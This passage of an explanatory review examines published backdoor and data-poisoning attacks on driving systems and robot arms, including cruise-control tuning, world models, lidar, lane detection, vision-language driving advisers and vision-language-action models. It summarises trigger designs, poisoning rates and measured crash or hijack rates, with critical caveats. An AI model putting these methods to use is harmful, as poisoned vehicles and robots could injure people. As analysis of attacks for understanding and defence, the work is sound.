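These disruption rates are the share of triggered trials in which the machine fails its task, whether or not it crashes. A car that stops on an empty road counts the same as one that swerves into a barrier. The baseline came from clean agents driving without the attack, not from clean agents that encountered the same manoeuvre, so difficult traffic could have caused some of the failures. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because failure rates were low in near-miss manoeuvres.

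### How often the trigger would happen by chance

A backdoor that is triggered by accident can injure people without an attacker on the road, and it can also alert the developer to the attack. The researchers looked for their three trigger manoeuvres in recordings of real American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing at the same moment accounted for 0.13% of passing events, and the other two manoeuvres were equivalent to 0.10% and 0.065%. They call the last two figures approximations because they had no natural total to divide by.

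The manoeuvres are rare for one car but not for a fleet. If other cars passed a poisoned car 20 times a day, a rate of 0.13% would produce the trigger about once every 38 days. In a fleet of 100 such cars, it would happen two or three times a day. The true rate could be higher, because the search counted only closely synchronised passes and the backdoor was less selective. The researchers tried to restrict it to cars passing at 60 mph, but it still went off at speeds from 25 to 80 mph.

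An attacker who wants one particular crash would therefore have trouble keeping this backdoor secret after a large deployment. Secrecy would matter less to someone who wants crashes anywhere, and he would not need to drive the trigger cars himself.

### A cruise control that amplifies one rhythm

A driving system also contains simpler controllers that turn a plan into throttle, braking and steering. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, poisoned the data used to tune these controllers. One common type, the PID controller, calculates its action $u_k$ at each time step from the current error $e_k$, such as the difference between the actual and the desired gap to the car ahead:

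$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i T_s\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i + K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change, and $T_s$ is the time between steps. Tuning the controller means choosing $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. The researchers also attacked a second common type of controller, LQR, which calculates its action from several measurements at once.

Every such controller responds more strongly to disturbances at some frequencies than at others, just as a swing moves furthest when pushed in time. The attack makes small changes to the recorded measurements and control actions so that the tuned controller overreacts to disturbances at one frequency. A constraint keeps the controlled system stable, since an engineer would reject a car that wobbled without being disturbed. In a lane-keeping controller, changing 10% of the data, each value by at most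 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset, raised the strongest response from the same size as the disturbance to about 2.5 times its size.

Burbano and colleagues tested the result in CARLA with three cars in a line. The attacker's car sped up and slowed down rhythmically, the car behind it copied the movement, and the victim's poisoned cruise control exaggerated it until the victim hit the middle car. They varied the speed from 72 to 104 km/h and the following distance between 15 and 20 metres. Cars with clean controllers never crashed. When the attacker's acceleration peaked at 3 m/s² or less, the poisoned car crashed in 33% of runs with a PID controller and 78% with LQR, and at peaks of 3.5 to 5 m/s² it crashed in every run.

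This is the clearest evidence here that poisoned data can cause a collision, because the researchers counted crashes and ran the same manoeuvre against cars with clean models. In the one crash they describe in detail, the victim was going 19 km/h faster than the car it hit. That crash involved a peak acceleration of only 2.5 m/s². The manoeuvre that always worked involved 5 m/s², which would take a car from standstill to 100 km/h in under six seconds and would be conspicuous in traffic.

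The lane-keeping test is harder to interpret. False readings of the lane's position pushed a car with a poisoned model over the line by up to 62% of its width, against 0% for a car with a clean model. But the researchers had set the false readings to the strength at which the car with the clean model just touches the line, so the 0% followed from the design. The 62% also measures how far the car crossed the line and is not a crash rate.

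To see whether testing would expose the backdoor, the researchers used Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres that cause crashes. In 30 runs on each poisoned cruise control, it found one crash with the PID controller and none with LQR. Acero always picks the action that brings the cars closer to a collision at the next moment, whereas this attack has to let the gap grow before closing it. Plotting the cruise control's response to different rhythms, a standard step in control engineering, is a more direct check and might work better. The poisoned LQR cruise control amplified its worst rhythm about fivefold, and an engineer would probably notice that peak in the plot.

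### A model that predicts an empty road

Some newer driving systems plan ahead with a world model, which predicts what the camera will see in the next few moments. A separate planning module then uses the prediction to choose the car's path. In symbols,

$$H = F_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_4), \qquad \hat{A} = G_\phi(H, c)$$

where the world model $F_\theta$ turns four camera frames into an internal prediction $H$, and the planner $G_\phi$ turns that prediction and a route command $c$ into a planned path $\hat{A}$. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned only the data for $F_\theta$. The planner learned from genuine paths.

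The experiment used VaViM, an open world model, and VaVAM, the planner built on it, with front-camera clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each clip had four frames as input and four for the model to predict. In the poisoned clips, the researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. Because the rider wasn't in the original footage, the last four frames showed a clear road, and the model learned that such riders disappear. A person who checked only those four frames would find nothing wrong, but anyone who watched all eight would see the rider vanish.

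The test clips showed the yellow rider in all four of the frames that the model watched.

| World model's fine-tuning data | Rider absent from prediction | Planned path continues ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

On ordinary clips, the poisoned systems predicted both the video and the car's path slightly better than the clean one, so normal tests would not have exposed them. Even in the clean system, the planner continued ahead in about two-thirds of the clips where the rider had disappeared from the prediction (12.5 out of 18.8), compared with only about 6% of the others. The planner depends on the prediction even without an attack, so corrupting the prediction is enough to mislead the planner.

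A rider in blue and a yellow bicycle also triggered the backdoor. Both errors occurred in 24.6% of clips with the blue rider and 31.4% with the yellow bicycle. Shuai and colleagues present these lower rates as evidence that the trigger is specific, but the rates are about 2 and 2.5 times the clean system's rate for the yellow rider. The researchers did not estimate how often the trigger would occur by chance. Delivery riders in yellow are common in some cities, and the backdoor might become apparent there within hours.

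The percentages are also less certain than they look. The paper lists only 28 validation clips for the 5% attack, and the reported success rates do not correspond to whole numbers out of 28, so the size of the test is unclear. A path counted as unsafe if it ended at least 1.0 units (presumably metres) further forward in a scene where the car should have yielded, but a car that was already braking might still cover that distance.

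Most importantly, no car moved in this experiment. Shuai and colleagues write that they "do not measure closed-loop collisions". In a closed loop, the rider would fill more of the image as the car approached, and the system would keep making new predictions. The trigger would stay in view, which could sustain the error until the crash. Or the rider might soon look too different from those in the poisoned clips for the error to continue, and the car would brake late but in time. Because the experiment used stored clips, it cannot show which outcome is more likely.

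The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also warns that when a system uses a world model to check whether planned actions are safe, a confident but wrong prediction can let a dangerous action pass. If the planner and the safety check both relied on the poisoned model, they would fail together.

### What the simulations leave out

None of these experiments included an independent emergency brake, so the reported crash and failure rates are for cars without one. In MetaDrive, the agent's outputs directly controlled steering, throttle and brakes. Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that their victims had no evasive technique, and suggest that detecting abnormal behaviour could partly reduce the attack's effects. A separate brake that monitors the gap ahead might have prevented some of the cruise-control crashes, but it would offer less protection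 against a sudden swerve.

The simulators also made the triggers easier for the agents to detect. The MetaDrive agents received a list of 259 numbers, including distances to nearby vehicles, the car's own speed and directions to the next checkpoint, so they did not have to find other cars in a camera image. A real car has to estimate where other cars are, and it may lose sight of one behind a lorry. The researchers tested imperfect sensing only mildly, by deleting 5% of the distance readings to imitate fog, and CoptiDICE still failed in 89% of triggered drives on medium roads.

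The agents are a poor match for commercial self-driving cars. Even without poisoning, a CoptiDICE agent failed on about one in five medium and hard drives, a rate no operator could accept on public roads. VaViM and VaVAM are closer to current designs because they work from real camera images, but Shuai and colleagues tested only this system, with one camera and one kind of trigger. The PID and LQR controllers are arguably the most realistic, since working vehicles use both types, but the attack applies only if a manufacturer tunes them automatically from data that an attacker can alter.

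A simulated crash also provides little evidence about whether poisoning is the easiest way to cause one. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) diverted a car in CARLA to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes without corrupting any training data. They did this by displaying changing patterns to the car's camera on a screen carried by the vehicle ahead.

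## Trials with real cameras, lidar and vehicles

Outside a simulator, a sensor has to register the trigger at whatever size, angle and brightness it has as the machine approaches. Researchers have tested this with real objects since 2017. In most of their trials, though, the poisoned model only analysed photographs or recordings afterwards, and its output did not control a machine. The main exception is a 2022 study of lane detection, in which a poisoned model steered a small vehicle into roadside trees.

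### A sticky note on a stop sign

The earliest trial, reported in *BadNets* (2017), relied on a single photograph. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model or downloads one that someone else has trained. Their attacker could therefore change the training data, the training settings and even the finished parameters. For the road-sign experiment, they poisoned a set of 8,612 American images. They digitally added a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a sticky note, to the signs and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

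On test images with pasted triggers, the three resulting models read 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within three percentage points of a clean model's. But the model with the bomb trigger got only 76% of speed-limit signs right, compared with 88% for the clean model, a drop that a developer might have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

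For the physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the model's confidence in a single answer, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would work. The test does show that a real object can activate a backdoor learned from images with the trigger pasted in.

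Gu and colleagues also retrained a poisoned model on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of Swedish signs correctly without the trigger and 61.6% with it. For a model that had started out clean, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived the retraining in a weaker form, causing extra mistakes on signs with the trigger. This test used dataset images, not real sticky notes.

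### Everyday objects on faces

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021) used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The task was face recognition, which doesn't move any machinery, but the experiment tested real triggers far more thoroughly than the stop-sign test, which used a single photograph.

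The attacker also used the physical object to poison the training data, adding real photographs of people wearing it, labelled with the wrong person's name. The attacker had no control over training and did not know the model's design. With 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects had target success rates of 94% to 100% on three models, except for white tape, which had 81% on one of them. Guessing would give 10%. The poisoning rate was high partly because the dataset was small. It had about 430 clean training photographs, so roughly 140 poisoned ones made up 25%.

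The earrings did worse, with success rates of 58% to 85%. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the earrings' position, since the models relied mainly on the centre of the face. When they edited the photos to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate on one model rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%. An attacker therefore can't choose just any object in view. A note on a stop sign is well placed, because the model has to process the sign.

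The researchers also trained models on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana digitally pasted in. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated these backdoors about as well as pasted ones. This matters for attacks on vehicles because pasting an object into existing road footage takes much less work than filming it in hundreds of places.

### Luggage on a car roof

In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, presented in November 2022, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to make a lidar detection model miss a car. Lidar produces a cloud of points, and the model draws a three-dimensional box around each car it finds. The researchers added computer-generated points to training scans to imitate an object on a car's roof, and deleted the boxes around those cars. The model learned not to detect a car with the object on its roof.

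A person checking the scans could notice a car without a box. In a second version, the researchers left the real cars alone and attached the object to decoys, clusters of points that resembled a car to the model but not to people. In an online survey, participants recognised the decoys in only 13.5% of observations.

The attacker in this study knew the design of the victim's model and supplied 14% of the training samples, but could not see the other data or control training. With 2% of the samples poisoned, the attack still hid more than half of the cars in tests on dataset scans.

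For the road tests, the researchers mounted a lidar on a car and drove it towards a black Honda, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The table gives the share of lidar frames in which the poisoned model missed the Honda.

| On the Honda's roof | Frames | Boxes deleted | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag, as in training | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Exercise ball, as in training | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Bag, 10 cm out of place | 427 | 92% | 89% |
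| Ball, 30 cm out of place | 152 | 90% | Not reported |
| Bag, with the Honda moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Ball, with another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |

These are strong results for a real sensor, and the tests included some of the disturbances an attacker would face on a road. If the model missed the car in nearly every frame, later frames could not correct the error in time. But frames from one approach resemble each other, so 187 frames provide much less evidence than 187 separate approaches would. The tests also started at 30 metres, and a car at motorway speed has to begin braking from much farther away.

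The researchers compared clean and poisoned models on the road only with nothing on the car's roof, and the poisoned models' detection rate was 6 or 7 percentage points lower. Some of the misses with luggage on the roof could therefore be due to the loaded car's unusual outline, which might also confuse a clean model. The poisoned model also did not control the approaching car, so the researchers measured missed detections, not failures to brake.

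### Traffic cones beside the lane

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, went further and used a poisoned model to steer a vehicle. A lane detection model finds the lane boundaries in a camera image, and the driving software uses them to decide where to go. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one lying on its side.

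The attacker was someone who supplies or labels training data, such as an outside annotation company, and did not know which type of model the victim would train. The researchers took images from TuSimple, a public dataset of road scenes, pasted the cones into them at a size that suited the camera, and redrew one lane boundary so that it led into the lane on the left. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images. The lowest poisoning rate was therefore

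$$\frac{20}{3{,}626} \approx 0.55\%$$

and the highest about 2.8%.

A lane detection model outputs lines made of many points, so its answers are not simply right or wrong. Han and colleagues instead measured how far the predicted direction of travel turned away from the correct one:

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

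Here $P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ is the point it should head for, and $P_t$ is the point that the predicted lane leads to. Both $P_g$ and $P_t$ are midpoints between the far ends of the lane's left and right boundaries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the directions from the car to these two points, so $\alpha$ is zero when the model is right.

The researchers tested four models that find lanes in different ways, each on 50 images with pasted cones. The table shows the average angle.

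| Lane detection model | Clean | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images | Average over all five amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 24.0° |

On images without cones, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones. For every model except UltraFast, 20 poisoned images had almost as much effect as 100. Because the dataset's size never changed, the experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset.

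The points seem to come from the camera image, where perspective exaggerates sideways movement, so 25 degrees in the image is a smaller angle on the road. For example, if the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the bottom of its image shows the road 4 metres ahead, an error of 25 degrees in the image for a point 40 metres away corresponds to about 9 degrees on the road. That would still put the destination about 6 metres to one side, nearly two lanes away.

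The formula also gives the same positive angle for errors to the left and to the right, so it measures disruption, not whether the car would go where the attacker wanted. An average of 23 degrees could mean that the error was about 23 degrees on every image, or that it was 46 degrees on half of them and zero on the rest. The researchers report that they inspected the images from a second version of the attack and found it effective on most of them, but they give no count.

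In their introduction they claim a success rate of about 96%, which is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they calculate a conventional success rate and describe it as "very low" for every model. They explain that the conventional measure counts all the lane boundaries in the image, while the attack affects only the car's own lane. That is a fair objection to the measure, but it does not explain where the 96% came from, so the angles are better evidence.

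The second version of the attack kept the labels correct. Developers usually shrink camera images before training, and shrinking gives some pixels much more influence than others. The researchers altered those pixels so that an image looked normal at full size but turned into a different scene when shrunk, with cones and a road that curved the other way. The average error with the trigger was 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker has to know how the victim shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detection models the researchers examined used one of two methods. Anyone who looked at the shrunken images would see the cones and the wrong lane markings.

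The researchers then put real cones on a road and in a car park, and tested the models on two vehicles. One was an Apollo D-Kit, a self-driving development vehicle from the Chinese company Baidu, and the other was a small unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston Robot. The ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road.

That collision links poisoned training data to a real impact, with a physical trigger in front of a real camera. The researchers had poisoned the dataset themselves, so the trial does not show that an outsider could have done it. They present the road results as pictures and videos and do not say how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the attack's success rate can't be determined from the footage. They also don't describe any independent braking system on the vehicles, and an accident with a small ground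 vehicle is a poor guide to what a car with such a system would do.

### A balloon and a model that advises the driver

Some experimental driving systems show a camera image to a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, and ask it what the car should do. Separate software turns the answer into steering and braking. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, tested an attack on this design called BadVLMDriver. The attacker supplies the finished model and so has full control of its training, much more than someone who contributes a few images to a dataset.

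The researchers used image-editing software to add objects such as balloons, footballs and traffic cones to 3,000 road scenes. They paired each edited scene with advice to brake or accelerate suddenly. They also trained the model on the unedited scenes with normal advice, because a model trained without those scenes gave the dangerous advice for almost every image.

The "real-world" test consisted of 100 photographs of people with balloons, 25 of footballs and 25 of cones. The researchers took some of them and collected others online. The poisoned model recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of the balloon photographs and sudden braking for 70%. Both rates were 92% for footballs. For cones they were reported as 65% and 70%, but each of 25 photographs counts for 4 percentage points, so either the rates or the number of photographs must be wrong. The model tended to fail in cluttered scenes,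 such as one with many bicycles.

The test used no car and produced only text, so the 92% is a rate of dangerous sentences. The test doesn't show whether a planner would follow or reject an instruction to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

Ni and colleagues also report how often the model gave the dangerous advice without a trigger, in tests on 1,000 ordinary road images. For the attack that paired a balloon with sudden acceleration, the rate was 1.1% in one set of results and 0.3% in another. For the attack that paired a cone with braking, it was 3.7%. The researchers treat these rates as low, but a car would query the model repeatedly. At one query a second, an error rate of 1.1% would produce an instruction to accelerate suddenly about every 90 seconds on average. The errors would probably cluster in similar scenes, but a test drive of an hour or two would likely reveal them.

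### Distance, weather and viewing angle

A pasted trigger is always clearly visible, whereas a real one has to be large enough in the image to make a difference. An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ covers about

$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Take a camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a field of view of 65 degrees, which makes $f$ about 1,000. At 10 metres, a sticky note 7.6 cm wide covers nearly 8 pixels. At 30 metres it covers 2.5 pixels, on a stop sign about 25 pixels wide.

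A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 32 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking for the stop sign while the note was still tiny in the camera image. The model could read the sign correctly from far away and misread it only after the car had begun to slow down. Whether the car then drove through the junction would depend on how the software weighed the later readings against the earlier ones, which a single photograph can't test. A sharper camera or a larger trigger would help the attacker.

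In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) attribute the low success rates of real-world attacks mainly to the size of the trigger. Earlier attacks on object detectors had pasted a trigger of the same size into every image, however far away the object was. Scaling the trigger with the object trains the model to recognise it at different distances. Gu and colleagues had already scaled the triggers on their road signs in 2017, but they could not match the angle at which each sign faced the camera.

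Even a trigger of the right size can fail, because light and rain change its pixels. Qian and colleagues found that this kind of disturbance could make a backdoored detector give the correct answer again. To prevent this, they calculate especially disruptive disturbances and train the model on triggers altered in that way. This method is better suited to an attacker who trains the model than to one who can only contribute data.

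*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* provides the most useful measurement of these conditions. The researchers put two types of real cone on four closed roads, by day and by night, and took 100 photographs. The attack succeeded on 57% of them, a lower rate than on digitally altered images. The researchers had expected a drop because the model had not been retrained on images from those roads. With only 100 photographs, the uncertainty is about 10 percentage points either way.

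When the researchers used software to add rain, blur or an obstruction to the same photographs, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%. At 45%, the attack succeeded about a fifth less often than before, though the researchers call the drop slight. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road, which an image filter may not reproduce.

Large triggers are less sensitive to poor image quality. Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed and added noise to their test photographs. The sunglasses and bandana kept working even when these changes noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary faces, while some smaller triggers became less effective at about the same rate as accuracy fell. Darkness matters little for lidar because the sensor supplies its own light, but the viewing angle still affects which side of an object the laser reaches. Zhang and colleagues allowed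 for this by generating the trigger's points from several directions, and in their road tests they approached the Honda from the left, the right and behind.

### Triggers that appear by accident

The changes that make a trigger more reliable can also make it less selective. Zhang and colleagues present the results with the cardboard box and the suitcase as evidence of robustness, since the attacker doesn't need the exact object used in training. But they also mean that a poisoned car could fail to detect other cars with ordinary luggage on their roofs. The developer might discover the backdoor this way in normal testing. If not, it could cause a crash that nobody had planned.

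Han and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring a particular arrangement of cones, and they found no example of it in common traffic datasets. However, a model might learn only part of the arrangement and react to any fallen cone, or to any two cones near the lane boundary, both of which are common at roadworks. The researchers report no tests with similar arrangements. In the MetaDrive simulations, poisoned cars often reacted to the wrong manoeuvre unless the attacker had added counter-examples, and cone triggers could have the same problem.

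*MOBA* (2025), a study of lidar attacks, uses a "Baby on Board" sign as its trigger. Such a sign would not look suspicious on a car, but many families have one. The backdoor could stay hidden in traffic only if the model had learned to respond to some feature that ordinary signs lack, perhaps the material that the study's title refers to. Otherwise, ordinary signs would set it off.

### Recent trials and commercial vehicles

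The 2025 trials still tested models on recorded data, not while the models were driving. For *MOBA*, researchers attached triggers to a real vehicle, collected about 500 matched camera and lidar samples at different distances and angles, and tested the poisoned models on them. The closed-road cone trial likewise tested a model on photographs. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which attacks models that assign every part of an image to a category such as road or pedestrian, discusses how someone might place a trigger on a parked car or the road surface, but that discussion reports no measurements from a moving vehicle.

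A poisoned model does not appear to have driven a real vehicle in any published trial from 2025 or 2026. There also appears to be no published test, from any year, of data poisoning against a commercial driving system. The closest work used a Baidu Apollo vehicle, but the vehicle was a development kit, and the researchers trained the poisoned lane detection models themselves.

This gap is weak evidence that commercial systems are safe, because outside researchers can hardly run the experiment. They would have to get poisoned data into a manufacturer's private dataset, wait for the company to train and release a new model, and then test it on a road. Buying a car and putting cones in front of it would not be enough, since a clean model has no backdoor to activate. A manufacturer could poison a copy of its own data and test the resulting model on a closed track, but it would not have to publish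 the results.

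## Trials with real robot arms

Outside researchers can hardly get poisoned data into the training set of a commercial car, but they can run most of the experiment themselves with a robot arm. They download an open model, fine-tune it on a few hundred recordings from their own laboratory, some of which are poisoned, and let it control an arm on a table. Arms with poisoned models often fail at their intended task when the trigger is present, but it is harder to make them carry out a different task chosen by the attacker.

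### How an arm learns from demonstrations

Most of these trials use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The models are trained on recordings called demonstrations. To make one, a person steers the arm through a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands.

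At every time step $t$, the model calculates an action

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(I_t, T, s_t)$$

from the camera image $I_t$, the instruction $T$ and, in many models, the arm's current state $s_t$. A typical action consists of seven numbers. Three of them move the hand, three turn it, and the last one opens or closes the gripper. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded actions become more probable. In a common version, the algorithm minimises

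$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, T, s_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of time steps in all the demonstrations together. Every recorded action counts as the right answer, including an attacker's.

### Why one odd demonstration can teach a whole movement

A 30-second demonstration at 20 commands a second contains 600 training examples. If a trigger object is in view throughout, all 600 link it to the same arm movement. Neighbouring frames look almost identical, so the model learns less from them than it would from 600 separate scenes, but still far more than from one mislabelled photograph. The demonstration's share of the data remains small, because the clean demonstrations also contain hundreds of examples each.

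The model also doesn't have to learn the movement from scratch. OpenVLA, an open model used in several of these experiments, was trained on 970,000 real-world demonstrations, according to *BadVLA* (2025), a paper on robot backdoors. It can reach, grasp and lift before fine-tuning, so a poisoned demonstration mainly has to change which object it reaches for.

The closed loop helps the attacker once the arm has moved a little towards the trigger object, because the next camera image then resembles the next step of the poisoned demonstration and the model continues it. The loop can also work against the attacker, since a grasp that slips by a centimetre may leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covered.

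These attacks depend on the poisoned actions forming a pattern. *BadVLA* tested pairing a visual trigger with random actions, and the resulting model failed every trial, with or without the trigger. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared random actions with reversed ones, which teach the arm to do the opposite of each recorded command. With random actions, the trigger made a small model called SmolVLA fail in 68% to 76% of trials, and the model succeeded in only 69% to 79% of trials without the trigger. With reversed actions, the trigger caused failure in 89% to 92% of trials, and the model succeeded in 90% to 92% without it.

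### Failing a task and completing the attacker's

Suppose someone tells a poisoned arm to put a can of soup in a basket while the trigger object is on the table. The arm might freeze, drop the soup, or pick up the trigger object and put it where the attacker wanted. All three outcomes raise the disruption rate, but only the last raises the target success rate. Any failure may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a production line, but causing a particular accident requires the arm to make a particular movement.

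In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. Their attack, GoBA, uses an object in the poisoned demonstrations as the trigger. The attacker can add demonstrations to a dataset, for instance by publishing them online, but doesn't control the training or know the victim's model. The poisoned demonstrations keep the same instructions as the clean ones.

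The researchers tested the attack in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, rather than on a real arm. Each task had 50 clean demonstrations. The trigger was a box with a toxic-material label, and the attacker's task was to pick it up and put it on the right side of the work surface. At a poisoning rate of 10%, or about five poisoned demonstrations per task, the model π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials on average, which is the paper's headline result. OpenVLA completed it in only 58.4%, although it failed its proper task almost every time. In most of the remaining trials, OpenVLA's arm touched the box but dropped it or put it in the wrong place. Neither model performed noticeably worse without the box.

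How easily the arm can grasp an object affects the attack's success more than the object's size does. When Zhou and colleagues used a packet of cookies as the trigger, OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 62.3% of trials. With a knife, the hardest of their objects to grasp, it did so in 25.6%, and in another 59.0% the arm touched the knife without completing the task. A fumbled knife might endanger someone nearby more than one the arm puts down neatly, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a low risk.

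Clutter also interfered with the attack. With two extra packets on the table, one of them close to the original, the arm completed the attacker's task in only 27.2% of trials. It sometimes swung back and forth between packets or picked one up and then stopped moving.

### The arm's starting position as the trigger

Guo and colleagues used a slightly unusual starting position of the arm as the trigger instead of an object, because changes in light and viewing angle can make trigger objects unreliable. The model receives the arm's position as joint readings, not as an image. The attacker alters 10% of the fine-tuning data without knowing the victim's model, and later sets the joints to the chosen position before the arm starts work.

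The trials covered five models on the SO-101, a cheap arm that users can 3D-print, and five tasks: putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. The reported attack success rates were 89.5% to 98.3%. Without the trigger, the same poisoned models failed in about 3% to 21% of trials.

These rates measure how often the attack disrupted the task, not how often it produced the outcome the attacker wanted. In the tennis example, the ball hardly moved. The researchers do not report how often a clean model fails from the altered starting position, so the unfamiliar start, rather than the poison, could have caused some of the failures.

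Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. In simulation, two of the poisoned models failed 52% and 54% of the long tasks without the trigger, but their attack success rates with the trigger were only 46% and 43%. Either the trigger made these models slightly better at the tasks, or the attack success rate doesn't count some ordinary failures.

The attack needs physical access as well as poisoned data. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm. The technician could sabotage the arm in simpler ways, although a backdoor might be harder to trace to them.

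### Attacks that need more than poisoned data

In *BadVLA*, the attacker trains the model on the customer's behalf. The attacker first trains the part that processes images to produce a very different internal representation when a trigger is present, then trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest never encounters the altered representation during training, so it produces useless movements when the trigger appears. In simulation, with a red mug in view as the trigger, a clean OpenVLA succeeded in 93% to 97% of trials and a backdoored one in at most 5%. The clean model's success shows that the mug alone did not cause the failures.

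Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRobot*, attacked robots that use separate models for planning, seeing and moving. Their attacker inserts an extra model with a backdoor into the system and leaves the robot's own training data unchanged. In one demonstration, a CD served as the trigger and changed an instruction to put rubbish in a bin into one to put the bin in the rubbish. They also ran experiments on a UR3e arm with 18 instructions. These trials show that a backdoor can redirect a real arm, but they are weak evidence about data poisoning because the attacker has to get the extra model into the robot's software.

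Guo and colleagues tried both attacks on their SO-101 arm and report success rates of 54% to 76% for *BadVLA* and 36% to 71% for the attack by Wang and colleagues. They do not explain how they adapted either one. Their version of *BadVLA* also did worse in simulation than the original, so the move to a real arm can't explain the whole drop in its success rate.

### Two poisoned demonstrations per task

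In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a real arm would complete the attacker's task from beginning to end. They fine-tuned the π0.5 model to control an AgileX PiPER, a six-joint arm. For each of four tasks, they used 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. The trigger was a blue cup. When the cup was on the table, the arm was meant to ignore its instruction and put the cup on a white plate.

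The table gives the number of trials out of 20 for each task.

| Proper task | Clean model succeeds, no trigger | Poisoned model succeeds, no trigger | Poisoned model completes attacker's task, trigger present | Poisoned model fails proper task, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bowl onto white plate | 15 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Toy apple into blue bowl | 14 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Yellow cup into blue tray | 14 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
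| Two-step task with apple, bowl and tray | 7 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Total out of 80 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 72 |

The target success rate was therefore 57.5%. With 80 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%.

The disruption rate of 90% looks more impressive, but the poisoned arm was not very good at its job to begin with. It failed 32 of 80 trials, or 40%, without the trigger. If $f_0$ is the failure rate without the trigger and $f_1$ the rate with it, the share of otherwise successful trials that the trigger spoiled is

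$$\frac{f_1 - f_0}{1 - f_0} = \frac{0.90 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 83\%$$

provided that the trigger never rescued a trial that would have failed anyway. In numbers of trials, the trigger accounts for about 40 of the 72 failures. The two-step task shows why the correction matters. The arm failed it 18 times with the trigger, but it had already failed 14 times without it.

The 46 completed attacks need no such correction, because ordinary clumsiness doesn't make an arm put a particular cup on a particular plate. All 46 are among the 72 failures, since Huang and colleagues counted an attack as complete only if the arm had not grasped the objects of its proper task. The arm also failed in 26 of the other 34 trials. At its usual failure rate it would have failed in about 14 of them, so the trigger probably caused about a dozen of these failures without producing the result the attacker wanted.

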